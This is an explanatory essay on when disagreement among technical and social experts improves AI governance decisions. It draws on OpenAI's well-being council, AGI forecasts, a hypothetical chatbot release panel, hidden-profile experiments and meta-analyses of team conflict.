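# Productive disagreement in AI safety deliberation: when conflicting expert views improve governance decisions

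## Who are the experts, and what do they disagree about?

Disagreement between expert advisers on AI safety is productive when it leads to a better governance decision than if they had agreed or kept quiet. A governance decision is a choice by a company, regulator, legislature or international body about how an AI system may be developed or used, such as releasing a model or writing a rule on chatbots for teenagers. Advisers on these decisions often contradict each other. Sometimes this exposes a mistake, and sometimes it delays the decision for a year and changes nothing. Researchers have mostly studied what makes the difference in groups that had nothing to do with AI, working on problems with a known right answer. AI governance problems rarely have one, so the findings apply only in part.

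Technical experts build, test or secure AI systems. Social experts, including psychologists, lawyers, economists, sociologists and ethicists, study how AI affects people and institutions. Some people are both, such as a computing professor who uses data to study mental health.

Companies may consult the two groups separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development. The company may take these reviews to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a separate council through which specialists in psychology, psychiatry and child development advise the company, which makes the decisions. Regulators consult outside specialists, legislatures call them as witnesses, and the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI.

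### Four objects of disagreement

A single dispute between experts is often several disputes. OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations, is a good example because the arguments became public. According to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, OpenAI's well-being council unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January. Members expected that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use adult mode. The company's age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week.

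Part of that is a dispute about facts and forecasts, namely how many minors would get through the age filter and how many adults would come to harm. Better data would narrow it. But even if everyone accepted the 12% figure, they could still disagree about values, and measuring the filter's accuracy would not settle that disagreement. Someone who puts adult freedom first can accept an error rate that someone who puts child protection first cannot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended the plan as a way to "treat adult users like adults", and some staff thought a ban on erotic chat followed the same logic as old bans on LGBT topics. The sides did not match the two kinds of expertise either, since OpenAI's own staff had also listed compulsive use and emotional over-reliance among the risks.

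Experts also disagree about what counts as evidence. One council member had argued from cases of users who took their own lives after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. Later that month, the company shelved the feature indefinitely and said it wanted to wait for long-term research, according to a Financial Times report recounted in The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Case reports are available years before long-term studies, but they cannot establish a rate of harm as those studies can. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace one of the first signs of trouble in 2025 to puzzling emails that users sent to Altman and other company leaders about their wonderful conversations with the chatbot. A clinician might recognise a pattern in such emails that an evaluator used to benchmarks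 would dismiss as anecdotal.

Experts can also disagree about how much an outsider's tests should weigh against a developer's own measurements, even when they agree on every transcript. In October 2026, for example, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called OpenAI's chatbot for teenagers an unacceptable risk after tests in which it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Social experts also criticise measurement itself. At a Stanford meeting of safety and ethics researchers in November 2023, participants worried that researchers turn concepts into metrics too early (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). Their example was intersectionality, the way disadvantages such as race and sex compound each other, which formal work often oversimplifies.

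Finally, experts can disagree about which problem they should be solving. When the British government prepared its 2023 AI Safety Summit, it recruited technical specialists and set up an advisory board from AI research and national security. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the design researcher Ewa Luger objected that the summit's focus on future "frontier" systems left out existing ones as "low risk", and asked for whom the risk was low. An engineer who is asked whether a model could help build a weapon and a sociologist who is asked whom AI already harms can both be right and still give conflicting advice on what a government should fund.

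Vallor and Luger support their case with the example of car safety, where engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died at higher rates. This is good evidence that people with narrow expertise can miss a danger, but weaker evidence that a mixed panel would have caught it.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Experts disagree most about facts when those facts lie in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined demandingly as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically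 useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and superforecasters expect it in 2047. The median expert gives a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, under the same condition.

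The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes much earlier dates. It forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the spring, the group's headline median was mid-2028 and the median of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland was mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier. It also compared events with AI 2027, a scenario the group had published the year before. At 75% of that scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. One of the three forecasters is more cautious, giving a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and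 an 80% chance by January 2035.

Much of the twenty-year gap between these forecasts comes from differences in the questions. An automated coder covers one occupation, while the institute's AGI covers every desk job and must also be affordable. The AI Futures Project also assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, and the institute's question has no such condition. One person could therefore hold both forecasts without contradiction. FutureSearch compared individual forecasters under a single definition of AGI, but concedes that the definition was a bit of a stretch for some of them.

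Some real disagreement remains. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts made up roughly half of the variation in the institute's earlier forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. When two of them argue in front of a committee, it is easy to forget that each expert's uncertainty is, on average, about as large as the disagreement between experts.

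One early result favours the faster forecasts, though it covers only software and only a few months. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The testing organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

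A disagreement is decision-relevant when it is large enough that the parties would choose different options. An adviser who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2050 may well disagree about how urgently a legislature needs a licensing law, but the same difference in timelines gives them no reason to disagree about a chatbot due out next month.

### Safety against ethics

Most commentary divides the experts differently, into an "AI safety" camp and an "AI ethics" camp. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other researchers objected that the letter put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing. The dispute reinforced this view of two camps.

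Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, checked that picture against 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of laboratories and individual researchers. They used software to map which terms occur together and to group papers by topic, then used the results to list risks and remedies for each field. One of them labelled every paper from its title and abstract. The fields overlap where a paper from one fits a category created for the other.

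Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety worry about systems nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, missing governance, opaque training data and malicious use. They often differ in purpose. Ethics researchers want explanations of an AI system's output so that people can hold someone to account when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failure. The two fields also use different methods. Ethics researchers frequently involve the people an AI system affects in its design, which is almost absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method absent from the ethics papers. The wording of the two literatures has grown more similar over the years, with safety moving towards ethics, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more similar.

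They distinguish four ways in which the camps deal with each other. In radical confrontation, each tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people decline to discuss their differences, often in the name of neutrality. In compartmentalised coexistence, the camps share conferences and committees but talk past one another, with one handling fairness and the other alignment. In critical bridging, they map their disagreements openly and work together on the problems both recognise, while acknowledging that other differences remain. They argue for critical bridging but did not compare how the four approaches affect decisions. They also grant that confrontation may be better where a compromise would only make a bad policy look acceptable.

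The study is less useful to a governance body because it counts two papers on "inadequate governance" as overlapping even if one author wants a ban and the other wants a voluntary standard. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also deliberately set aside cases where the two fields' proposals are incompatible, the cases where a decision-maker most needs help.

They also assumed the division into two camps to keep the work manageable. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, think the division itself does damage, though they accept that it reflects real differences. People on the safety side think uncontrollable AI is much more likely, and their work tends towards the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations. People on the ethics side give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But many researchers hold combinations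 of views that fit neither stereotype, and security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people outside the rich countries do not belong to either camp. Once opinions split into two blocs, people find it easier to pigeonhole an opponent, and fewer members of each bloc can vouch for the other side.

An argument at the Stanford workshop shows how poorly the labels can fit. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, started from a formal result in technical safety. Suppose a person cares about several independent things, and a system optimises a measure that leaves one of them out. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually makes that person arbitrarily worse off, because it sacrifices whatever the measure omits. If each of those things instead matters to a different person, the same mathematics implies that a system that ignores someone's interests will eventually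 harm them. This is a technical argument for the wide participation that ethics researchers ask for. Some audience members doubted that real interests are independent enough for the proof to apply.

Both camps also include technical and social experts. The ethics conferences publish plenty of mathematics on fairness, and the safety papers include work from governance institutes. So knowing an adviser's camp should not replace asking what the adviser thinks about the decision at hand.

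### What a better decision would be

Experimenters who study groups usually measure accuracy, because they know the right answer to the problem they set. A governance decision can also be better in other ways. It can be safer if wrong, because a mistake would do limited harm and can still be undone. It can be more legitimate, because the people it affects have reason to accept it even when they lose. It can also come in time to make a difference.

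These qualities can conflict. Waiting for long-term research on erotic chatbots should make the eventual decision more accurate, and it is also the cautious course because the feature is not on the market. But when millions of people already use a chatbot, waiting leaves them exposed to any harm the chatbot causes. Caution also takes time. OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), and the company acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow down releases.

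Legitimacy is harder to assess. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with members of four groups marginalised in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a language model. Valenzuela and Harding report that these rules differed in important ways from those developers had written, and that participants said the process made them feel empowered. The workshop audience still questioned whether a process run by a leading AI developer could make the rules legitimate. There is also no answer key to show which set of rules was more accurate. Expert agreement does not establish legitimacy either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

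### The release panel

An invented example shows how these disagreements can arise together. A company plans to launch a companion chatbot in six weeks. The chatbot talks with its user every day, remembers earlier conversations and keeps a consistent character. The company asks four advisers, the release panel, to choose between full release, restricted release and holding back. Restricted release would mean adults only, a cap on the number of users and a review after three months.

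The evaluator has run several hundred scripted conversations, nearly all short, and found few harmful replies. She leans towards full release. The security engineer found that a teenager can get past the age check with a parent's account, and he prefers restricted release. The clinical psychologist wants to hold the product back because she has treated people whose dependence on a chatbot grew over months. The consumer lawyer knows that the company may have to prove its advertising claim that the product relieves loneliness. He would accept a restricted release if the company removed that claim.

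The evaluator and the psychologist appear to disagree about a factual question, how dangerous the chatbot is. Their dispute is at least as much about evidence, since short tests cannot detect a dependence that takes months to form, and a clinic's patients cannot show how common it is. Whether a lonely adult should be free to take the risk is a question of values. The lawyer may think that the panel is addressing the wrong problem and should judge the company's promises before the chatbot's replies. Even the option that seems least harmful if it turns out to be wrong could hurt people, because withdrawing the chatbot after three months would take a companion away from users who have grown attached to it.

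When the panel first meets, each member knows the others' professions and none of the others' findings.

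## Does disagreement improve a group's decision?

A group can hold all the facts it needs to make the best decision and still choose a worse option, because each member has only some of them. In the hardest version of this problem, which psychologists call a hidden profile, each member's own facts favour an inferior option, and the group can identify the best one only by combining facts that individual members hold alone. Hidden profiles are useful for studying disagreement because the experimenter controls who knows what. If groups that start out divided find the best option more often than groups that start out united, the difference cannot be due to their members being better informed.

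### The release panel as a hidden profile

The four advisers on the release panel arrived with conflicting recommendations. Suppose instead that all four favour full release at first. They have read the same briefing from the company, which lists four advantages of full release: it would reach the largest number of lonely people, earn the most money, beat a rival's product to market and quickly produce data for improving the chatbot. The briefing also says that restricted release would expose fewer people to any fault and let the company lift the limits later, but would require customers to join a waiting list.

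Each adviser also knows one drawback of full release that the others do not. Three of these are familiar: the engineer knows about the gap in the age check, the psychologist about slow-growing dependence, and the lawyer about the unproven advertising claim. The evaluator has noticed that the chatbot's replies got worse in the few long conversations she ran.

Each adviser also knows one further advantage of restricted release. With a cap on users, the engineer's team could check suspicious accounts by hand, and the evaluator could read a sample of the long conversations. The psychologist knows of a questionnaire that detects early signs of dependence within three months. The lawyer knows that a limited trial could supply the missing proof for the advertisement.

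The table counts one point for each advantage and takes one away for each drawback. It leaves out holding back.

| Option | Facts all four know | Facts only one adviser knows | Each adviser's score | Score on all the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 4 advantages | 4 drawbacks, one per adviser | 4 − 1 = +3 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Restricted release | 2 advantages, 1 drawback | 4 advantages, one per adviser | 2 − 1 + 1 = +2 | 2 − 1 + 4 = +5 |

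If the advisers voted before talking, full release would win by four votes to none, even though the panel's combined information puts restricted release five points ahead. A little discussion would correct this, because an adviser who hears both private facts from just one colleague scores full release at +2 and restricted release at +3, and changes her mind.

### Why talking often fails to help

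Groups nevertheless fail at most problems of this kind. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) describe two causes. One is that groups often bargain over their first preferences before anyone has laid out the facts. If members already prefer the same option, they have nothing to bargain over and the meeting ends. In one group in their experiment, members compared preferences, found that they all favored the same candidate, and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts.

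The other cause is that some facts are more likely to come up in discussion than others. A fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. If each of the four advisers has an even chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact they all know comes up 94% of the time, and a fact only one knows comes up 50% of the time. People also tend to raise and repeat facts that support their own preference. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, suggest that this is partly a social convention, since people expect one another to argue for the option they prefer. Both tendencies make the drawbacks of full release less likely to come up, because only one adviser knows each drawback and that adviser favours full release.

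The quality of a group's decision depends partly on which facts the group neglects. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members talked more about the facts they all knew beforehand, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

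Even a complete exchange of facts would leave many groups with the wrong answer. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) let people form a first preference from partial facts, then gave them the full set in writing so that discussion couldn't distort the exchange. Many stuck with their first choice. From a comparison with real groups, Faulmüller and colleagues conclude that almost half of all groups would still fail if every relevant fact came out. People may check a fact more closely when it contradicts their view, and so find more wrong with it, even when they aren't being defensive.

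### Conflict without a benefit

Stasser and Titus's experiment started this line of research. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and the other two had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A. When the experimenters split the facts into a hidden profile, only 18% chose A.

Discussion tended to reinforce the members' mistake. In the groups whose facts all favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% after it. Members of the hidden-profile groups also remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, even though most groups had known those points from the start.

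Stasser and Titus had expected conflict to help. In some groups they gave two members facts that favoured B and the other two members facts that favoured C, hoping that the two sides would discover A, the best candidate, as they argued. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the groups whose facts all favoured B, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only seven hidden-profile groups chose A, and each included at least two members who had supported A from the beginning.

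The experiment may hardly have tested disagreement, so its result may be weaker evidence against it than it looks. People who receive conflicting facts do not always form conflicting preferences. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, a later calculation showed that at most 15 of the 57 groups began with the pattern of preferences the experimenters had planned. They add that the two sides in a group split two against two may also influence each other differently from a lone dissenter and a majority.

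Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, studied groups of three who had to pick one of three candidates for a professorship. They sorted the groups by their members' actual preferences. None of the groups whose members all preferred the same candidate chose the best one, compared with 5% of groups with one dissenter and 50% of groups in which each member preferred a different candidate. But with three candidates and three different preferences, one member must have preferred the best candidate. These groups may therefore have succeeded because someone argued for the right answer, and the disagreement itself may have contributed nothing.

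### Dissent when nobody is right

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a fourth candidate, so that three people could all disagree and all be wrong. In their study, 447 students played the selection committee of an airline choosing a long-distance pilot. Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good and three bad, and the others each had four good and six bad. Each student saw only some of these attributes, three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others.

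The students memorised what they had read, named their favourite and handed the sheets back. Only then did the experimenters form groups of three, using the favourites to make some groups united and others divided. The groups had to reach a unanimous decision. After faulty recordings had cost the experimenters 14 groups, 135 remained:

| How the group started | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
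| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

When members initially favored different wrong candidates, about a quarter of groups chose the right one, and the rest still chose wrongly. Most studies of group decisions find that groups hardly ever choose an option that no member initially wanted. This result is the best evidence that disagreement itself can improve a decision, even when nobody starts with the right answer. The size of the improvement is much less certain because the samples are small. In total, 12 of 46 groups with disagreement chose the right candidate, compared with 2 of 28 without it, and a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from 3 to 35 percentage points.

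A dissenter who was right helped more, even though she had no more facts than anyone else and could not prove her case at the start. Of the groups with such a dissenter, 62% succeeded. At most a third would have done so if groups had followed their majority or chosen candidates in proportion to their initial support. Outside the laboratory, the two benefits occur together because a panel with more varied opinions is also more likely to include someone who is right.

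Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for united ones. They raised 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%, and came back to each one about twice as often. The extra facts included some about the best candidate. Once Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accounted for how much a group had talked about that candidate, starting out divided no longer made a detectable difference. This fits the idea that dissent works by getting neglected facts discussed, though a group that begins to see a candidate's merits will also talk about him more.

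Members of divided groups raised 56% to 63% of the facts that only one member knew, depending on how the group was divided, compared with 42% in united groups. But they also raised more of the shared facts, so their discussions favoured shared facts nearly as strongly. When divided groups repeated facts, they balanced shared and unshared ones more evenly than united groups did. They gained mostly by raising more facts overall, and would have gained more if each member had also gone through her own list of facts.

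One dissenter against two worked about as well as a three-way split (success rates of 44% and 43%), whereas in the professorship experiment only the three-way split had helped. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the pilot problem was easier because the best pilot stood out once some of the facts were known, so a moderate amount of extra discussion was enough. If they are right, a single dissenter may be enough when the evidence clearly favors one option, but a close decision may need a wider spread of opinion.

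### What the pooled studies add

Far more studies have tested whether groups decide better when they pool their facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years and found that groups decided better when they discussed more of the information that only some members held. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), whose abstract is quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Talk Is Not About Info*, combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups and 17,279 people. They found that teams that shared more information performed better in every category of study compared. The Psychologist reports that sharing unique information helped most when the discussion was highly structured, and that the two researchers concluded that teams fail to share information when they most need to.

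Longer meetings alone do little to improve a group's decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues mention several experiments in which groups discussed more and decided no better. In a later meta-analysis of team communication in general, Marlow (2018) found that the quality of communication mattered more for performance than its frequency. Performance was most strongly linked to information elaboration, which roughly means working through what other members contribute. The model in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) is consistent with this. In that model, a group can outperform its members only if both the group's discussion of the facts and the members' own thinking about them are intensive and unbiased.

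More recent work on hidden profiles does not replace these large reviews. For example, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* combines nine experiments on individual decisions, all by a single team.

Hundreds of comparisons connect sharing information with better decisions, but none of these meta-analyses establishes that disagreement makes groups share more. The evidence for that claim comes from a handful of experiments, of which the pilot experiment is the clearest. If a panel could be led to share its information in another way, it would have less need of dissent.

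### From student groups to AI governance

The students in the pilot experiment were 24 years old on average and had learned everything they knew about the problem in 25 minutes. Experts know much more, but the neatness of the problem is probably a bigger obstacle to applying the results than the students' age.

The experimenters told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that the task was to find him. That assurance gives a group a reason to keep looking when its first answer seems doubtful, but nobody can give it to a governance panel. Stasser and Titus defined the "best" option more modestly, as the one with the most support in the facts the group held between them, and explicitly did not mean that it was correct. A panel on AI can aim for that, and a decision that uses everything its members know should usually be better than one that ignores half of it.

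But even this modest standard is hard to apply when people disagree about values. The experimenters had picked attributes that other students rated as similarly important, so it made sense to count them. On the release panel, an adviser may care much more about reaching lonely people, or about beating the rival, than about anything the others know. If she counts each of the four advantages of full release as more than 2.25 points and everything else as one, she will still prefer full release after hearing all the facts, because 4 × 2.25 − 4 = 5. Her colleagues can call her priorities wrong, but the group has not failed to share information.

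The facts about the pilots were also true, short and easy to understand, while the psychologist's main fact is a clinical impression, which is much harder to judge. People already check unwelcome facts more closely than welcome ones, and experts from different fields have more reason to doubt each other's evidence. A mixed panel of technical and social experts may therefore benefit less from the same exchange than the students did.

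Everyone in the experiment also had the same incentive, because each member entered a raffle for a music voucher if their group chose correctly. Nobody lost anything by speaking up. The security engineer, by contrast, might have built the age check whose flaw he would have to reveal. *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, a review of hidden-profile research, questions the usual assumption that group members cooperate and looks at what happens when they compete. On an advisory panel with commercial or professional rivalries, members may withhold the facts that the others need.

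The grouping was only partly random. The experimenters made united groups whenever they could, because these were the hardest to get by chance. They also had to wait for students who favoured the best candidate despite misleading facts. Such students may also have been unusually persuasive or independent-minded, which could account for part of the 62%. The comparison between 7% and 26% does not have this problem, since nobody in those groups favoured the best candidate, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

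Studies of real organisations are closer to AI governance but give weaker evidence about causes. Researchers have often asked managers after a decision how much dissent there was and how well the decision turned out. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that managers who believe debate improves decisions may remember more debate before good decisions.

Someone who sets up an AI panel also has to know what its members think before inviting them. That is feasible for a panel on one release, but a standing council cannot change its membership for each decision. It may need a substitute, such as an assigned devil's advocate, which improved choices in *Uncovering hidden profiles* but also increased personal friction. However, a standing council may benefit from having members who know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect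 in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When individual members had critical clues that the others lacked, groups that included people who knew each other did best, because they pooled what they knew.

The finding that carries over most safely is that groups whose members all favoured the same option before they talked had the shortest discussions and left almost half the facts unmentioned. When a panel of experts from different fields agrees in the first ten minutes, its chair has a good reason to ask each of them what they know that the others might not. Sharing this knowledge is harder when a company consults technical and social experts through separate bodies, as OpenAI does with its safety reviews and its well-being council. What only one body knows is then combined with what the other knows only if someone inside the company compares their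 advice.

### When there is no answer to find

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) make a philosophical case for disagreement in AI development. They discuss tasks such as labelling training data, writing rules for a model's behaviour and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They draw on earlier research in philosophy and the social sciences and report no experiment of their own.

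Fazelpour and Fleisher mainly argue against the assumption that disagreement matters only for subjective questions, and that when a question has a true answer, differing opinions are errors to average away. They imagine an evaluator who knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with a model's output, and so notices that the output creates a privacy risk. If the evaluators work alone and settle the matter by majority vote, they discard her judgement as an outlier, even though only she had the relevant fact. The release panel would make much the same mistake if it voted before talking.

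They give four reasons to value disagreement. People with different backgrounds know different things, and they prepare more thoroughly when they expect others to see the matter differently. People who have worked together to resist a form of oppression may recognise it where others do not. Opponents in an argument owe each other reasons, and each side looks for evidence that the other has no motive to find. Finally, disagreement is itself evidence, since learning that a well-informed colleague disagrees is usually a reason to be less confident.

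The first three all depend on who takes part and how they behave. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that belonging to a marginalised group does not by itself give someone the relevant insight, and that a panel which assumes otherwise will be falsely confident that it has included the right people. The same is true of professions, since a psychologist who has read only the company's briefing adds no private facts to the release panel. Fazelpour and Fleisher also accept that diverse groups have more friction and more trouble understanding each other. They think the benefits depend on members being able to speak as equals.

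The argument about confidence is the most useful one for AI governance because it applies even when nobody knows the right answer or changes their mind. It assumes that the dissenter is well informed, and Fazelpour and Fleisher do not test whether decision-makers become less confident when experts disagree. Suppose the release panel has shared every fact and the evaluator still prefers full release because she doubts that the psychologist's patients resemble ordinary users. The company now knows that two competent people have drawn different conclusions about dependence from the same evidence. It should therefore be less sure of the risk than it was after several hundred short tests, which strengthens the case for restricted release.

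## Which kinds of disagreement help and which do harm?

Task conflict is disagreement about the content of a decision, while relationship conflict is personal friction, dislike or distrust between members. The evaluator on the release panel is in task conflict with the psychologist if she doubts that the psychologist's patients resemble ordinary users but still wants to hear more from her. Relationship conflict arises if the evaluator decides that the psychologist is an alarmist who wants the product to fail.

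By about 2000, management textbooks were teaching that task conflict mostly helps a team and relationship conflict hurts it. The idea owed much to the organisational psychologist Karen Jehn, who argued that people who disagree about a complex task with no standard solution examine it more closely, whereas people who dislike each other spend time and energy on their conflict instead of the task. Researchers have since tested the idea in three large reviews. Relationship conflict was associated with worse performance in all three, but the results for task conflict differ.

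### Three reviews of team conflict

Most studies in these reviews relied on questionnaires. The most common one, Jehn's, asks team members how often they disagree about the work and, separately, how much friction and anger there is in the group. Researchers then correlate the answers with the team's performance. A correlation of zero means that conflict and performance are unrelated, and a negative one means that teams with more conflict tend to do worse.

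De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, combined 30 studies and found task conflict and relationship conflict about equally bad. They advised colleagues to stop assuming that task conflict improves performance. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, combined 116 studies and found almost no link between task conflict and performance. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2026), in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, used 268 samples of teams and found the link negative again, though weak.

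| Review | Task conflict and performance | Relationship conflict and performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Dreu and Weingart | −.23 (25 studies) | −.22 (24 studies) |
| de Wit and colleagues | −.01 (95 studies) | −.16 (80 studies) |
| Yuan and colleagues | −.09 (211 samples) | −.28 (204 samples) |

None of these correlations is large. If conflict and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.28 means about 41% of teams with above-average relationship conflict still perform better than average. For task conflict, with a correlation of −.09, the figure is 47%, compared with 50% if conflict made no difference.

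The reviewers disagree about task conflict mainly because they covered different studies. When De Wit and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the studies that existed in 2003, they found much the same pattern as De Dreu and Weingart, so the change came from newer research. Yuan and colleagues kept to the methods of the 2012 review so that they could attribute any new result to the larger body of evidence.

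The average correlation between task conflict and team performance has changed so much as studies accumulate that it is a poor guide to any particular team. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation ranges from −.48 to +.30 in the middle 80% of settings. Teams that argue more about the work therefore do considerably worse in some settings and better in others.

The most relevant studies for an advisory panel are of groups that make decisions, and there are few of them. De Dreu and Weingart included four studies of teams that, much like a panel on AI, had to reach consensus on issues with no right answer. The correlation with performance was −.20 for task conflict and −.39 for relationship conflict. De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict had a correlation with performance of +.09 in top management teams and −.21 in teams lower down the organisation, but Yuan and colleagues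 found no reliable difference between top management teams and the rest. When Yuan and colleagues looked only at studies that had measured decision quality, its correlation with task conflict was +.19, but this was based on only eight samples, with a 95% interval from −.29 to +.67. The surveys don't establish whether task conflict makes decisions better or worse.

They also can't separate cause from effect very well. A failing team has more to argue about, and its members may blame each other. De Dreu and Weingart raise this problem, and some newer results also suggest it. Yuan and colleagues put the correlation between task conflict and performance at about −.26 in studies where members rated their own team, compared with −.08 where someone else did the rating or the researchers had an objective measure. People who have just argued may think less of their team's work.

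In the pilot experiment, by contrast, groups that started out divided made better choices. Both findings could be right if the surveys partly measure the failure to resolve disagreements, though this is only one possible explanation. The groups in the experiment met only once, whereas a questionnaire records the disagreement that members remember, often after weeks of working together. A panel that settles an argument in one meeting may later report less conflict than a panel that has the same argument every week, so a low conflict score doesn't necessarily mean that everyone agreed from the start.

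### How an argument becomes personal

Teams that argue about the work (task conflict) also tend to have more personal friction (relationship conflict). De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of .54 between the two, though it varied widely between studies. Task conflict did little harm to performance where this correlation was low (−.10) and more where it was high (−.35). Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in many more samples. Their results imply that task conflict would have a correlation with performance of about +.07 if it were unrelated to relationship conflict, which is too close to zero to count as a benefit, and −.33 if the two always rose and fell together.

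De Wit and colleagues tried to isolate task conflict by statistically holding other kinds of conflict constant. It then had a small positive link with performance, although the interval only just excluded zero. They warn that comparisons between studies cannot show what happens inside a single group. Still, all three reviews raise the same practical question of how to keep arguments about the work from becoming personal.

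Disagreement becomes personal most easily when someone takes a criticism of their evidence as a criticism of themselves. Suppose the psychologist says that short test conversations cannot detect a dependence that takes months to form. This is true, but the evaluator has spent three weeks on several hundred of those conversations, and it sounds to her as if she has wasted her time. She asks whether the psychologist has any evidence beyond a handful of patients. The psychologist has heard engineers dismiss clinical experience before. By now each has questioned the other's competence, though neither has said anything false about the chatbot. At the next meeting, the evaluator keeps her doubts about the long conversations to herself.

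Members may be especially likely to take offence in disputes about what counts as evidence, because these disputes can call their training into question. A dispute about facts, such as how many teenagers get past the age check, gives them less reason to take offence. This is a guess, since no study in the three reviews separates disputes in this way.

Hostility also makes people think less well. De Dreu and Weingart describe an experiment by Carnevale and Probst (1998) in which people who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly and solved problems more creatively than people who expected no conflict, while those who expected a competitive, hostile negotiation became much less flexible and creative. Carnevale and Probst suggested that intense conflict takes up mental capacity that people need for the problem. In his dissertation, de Wit likewise concludes that whether a group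 benefits from task conflict depends on whether relationship conflict is present and on members' cardiovascular responses.

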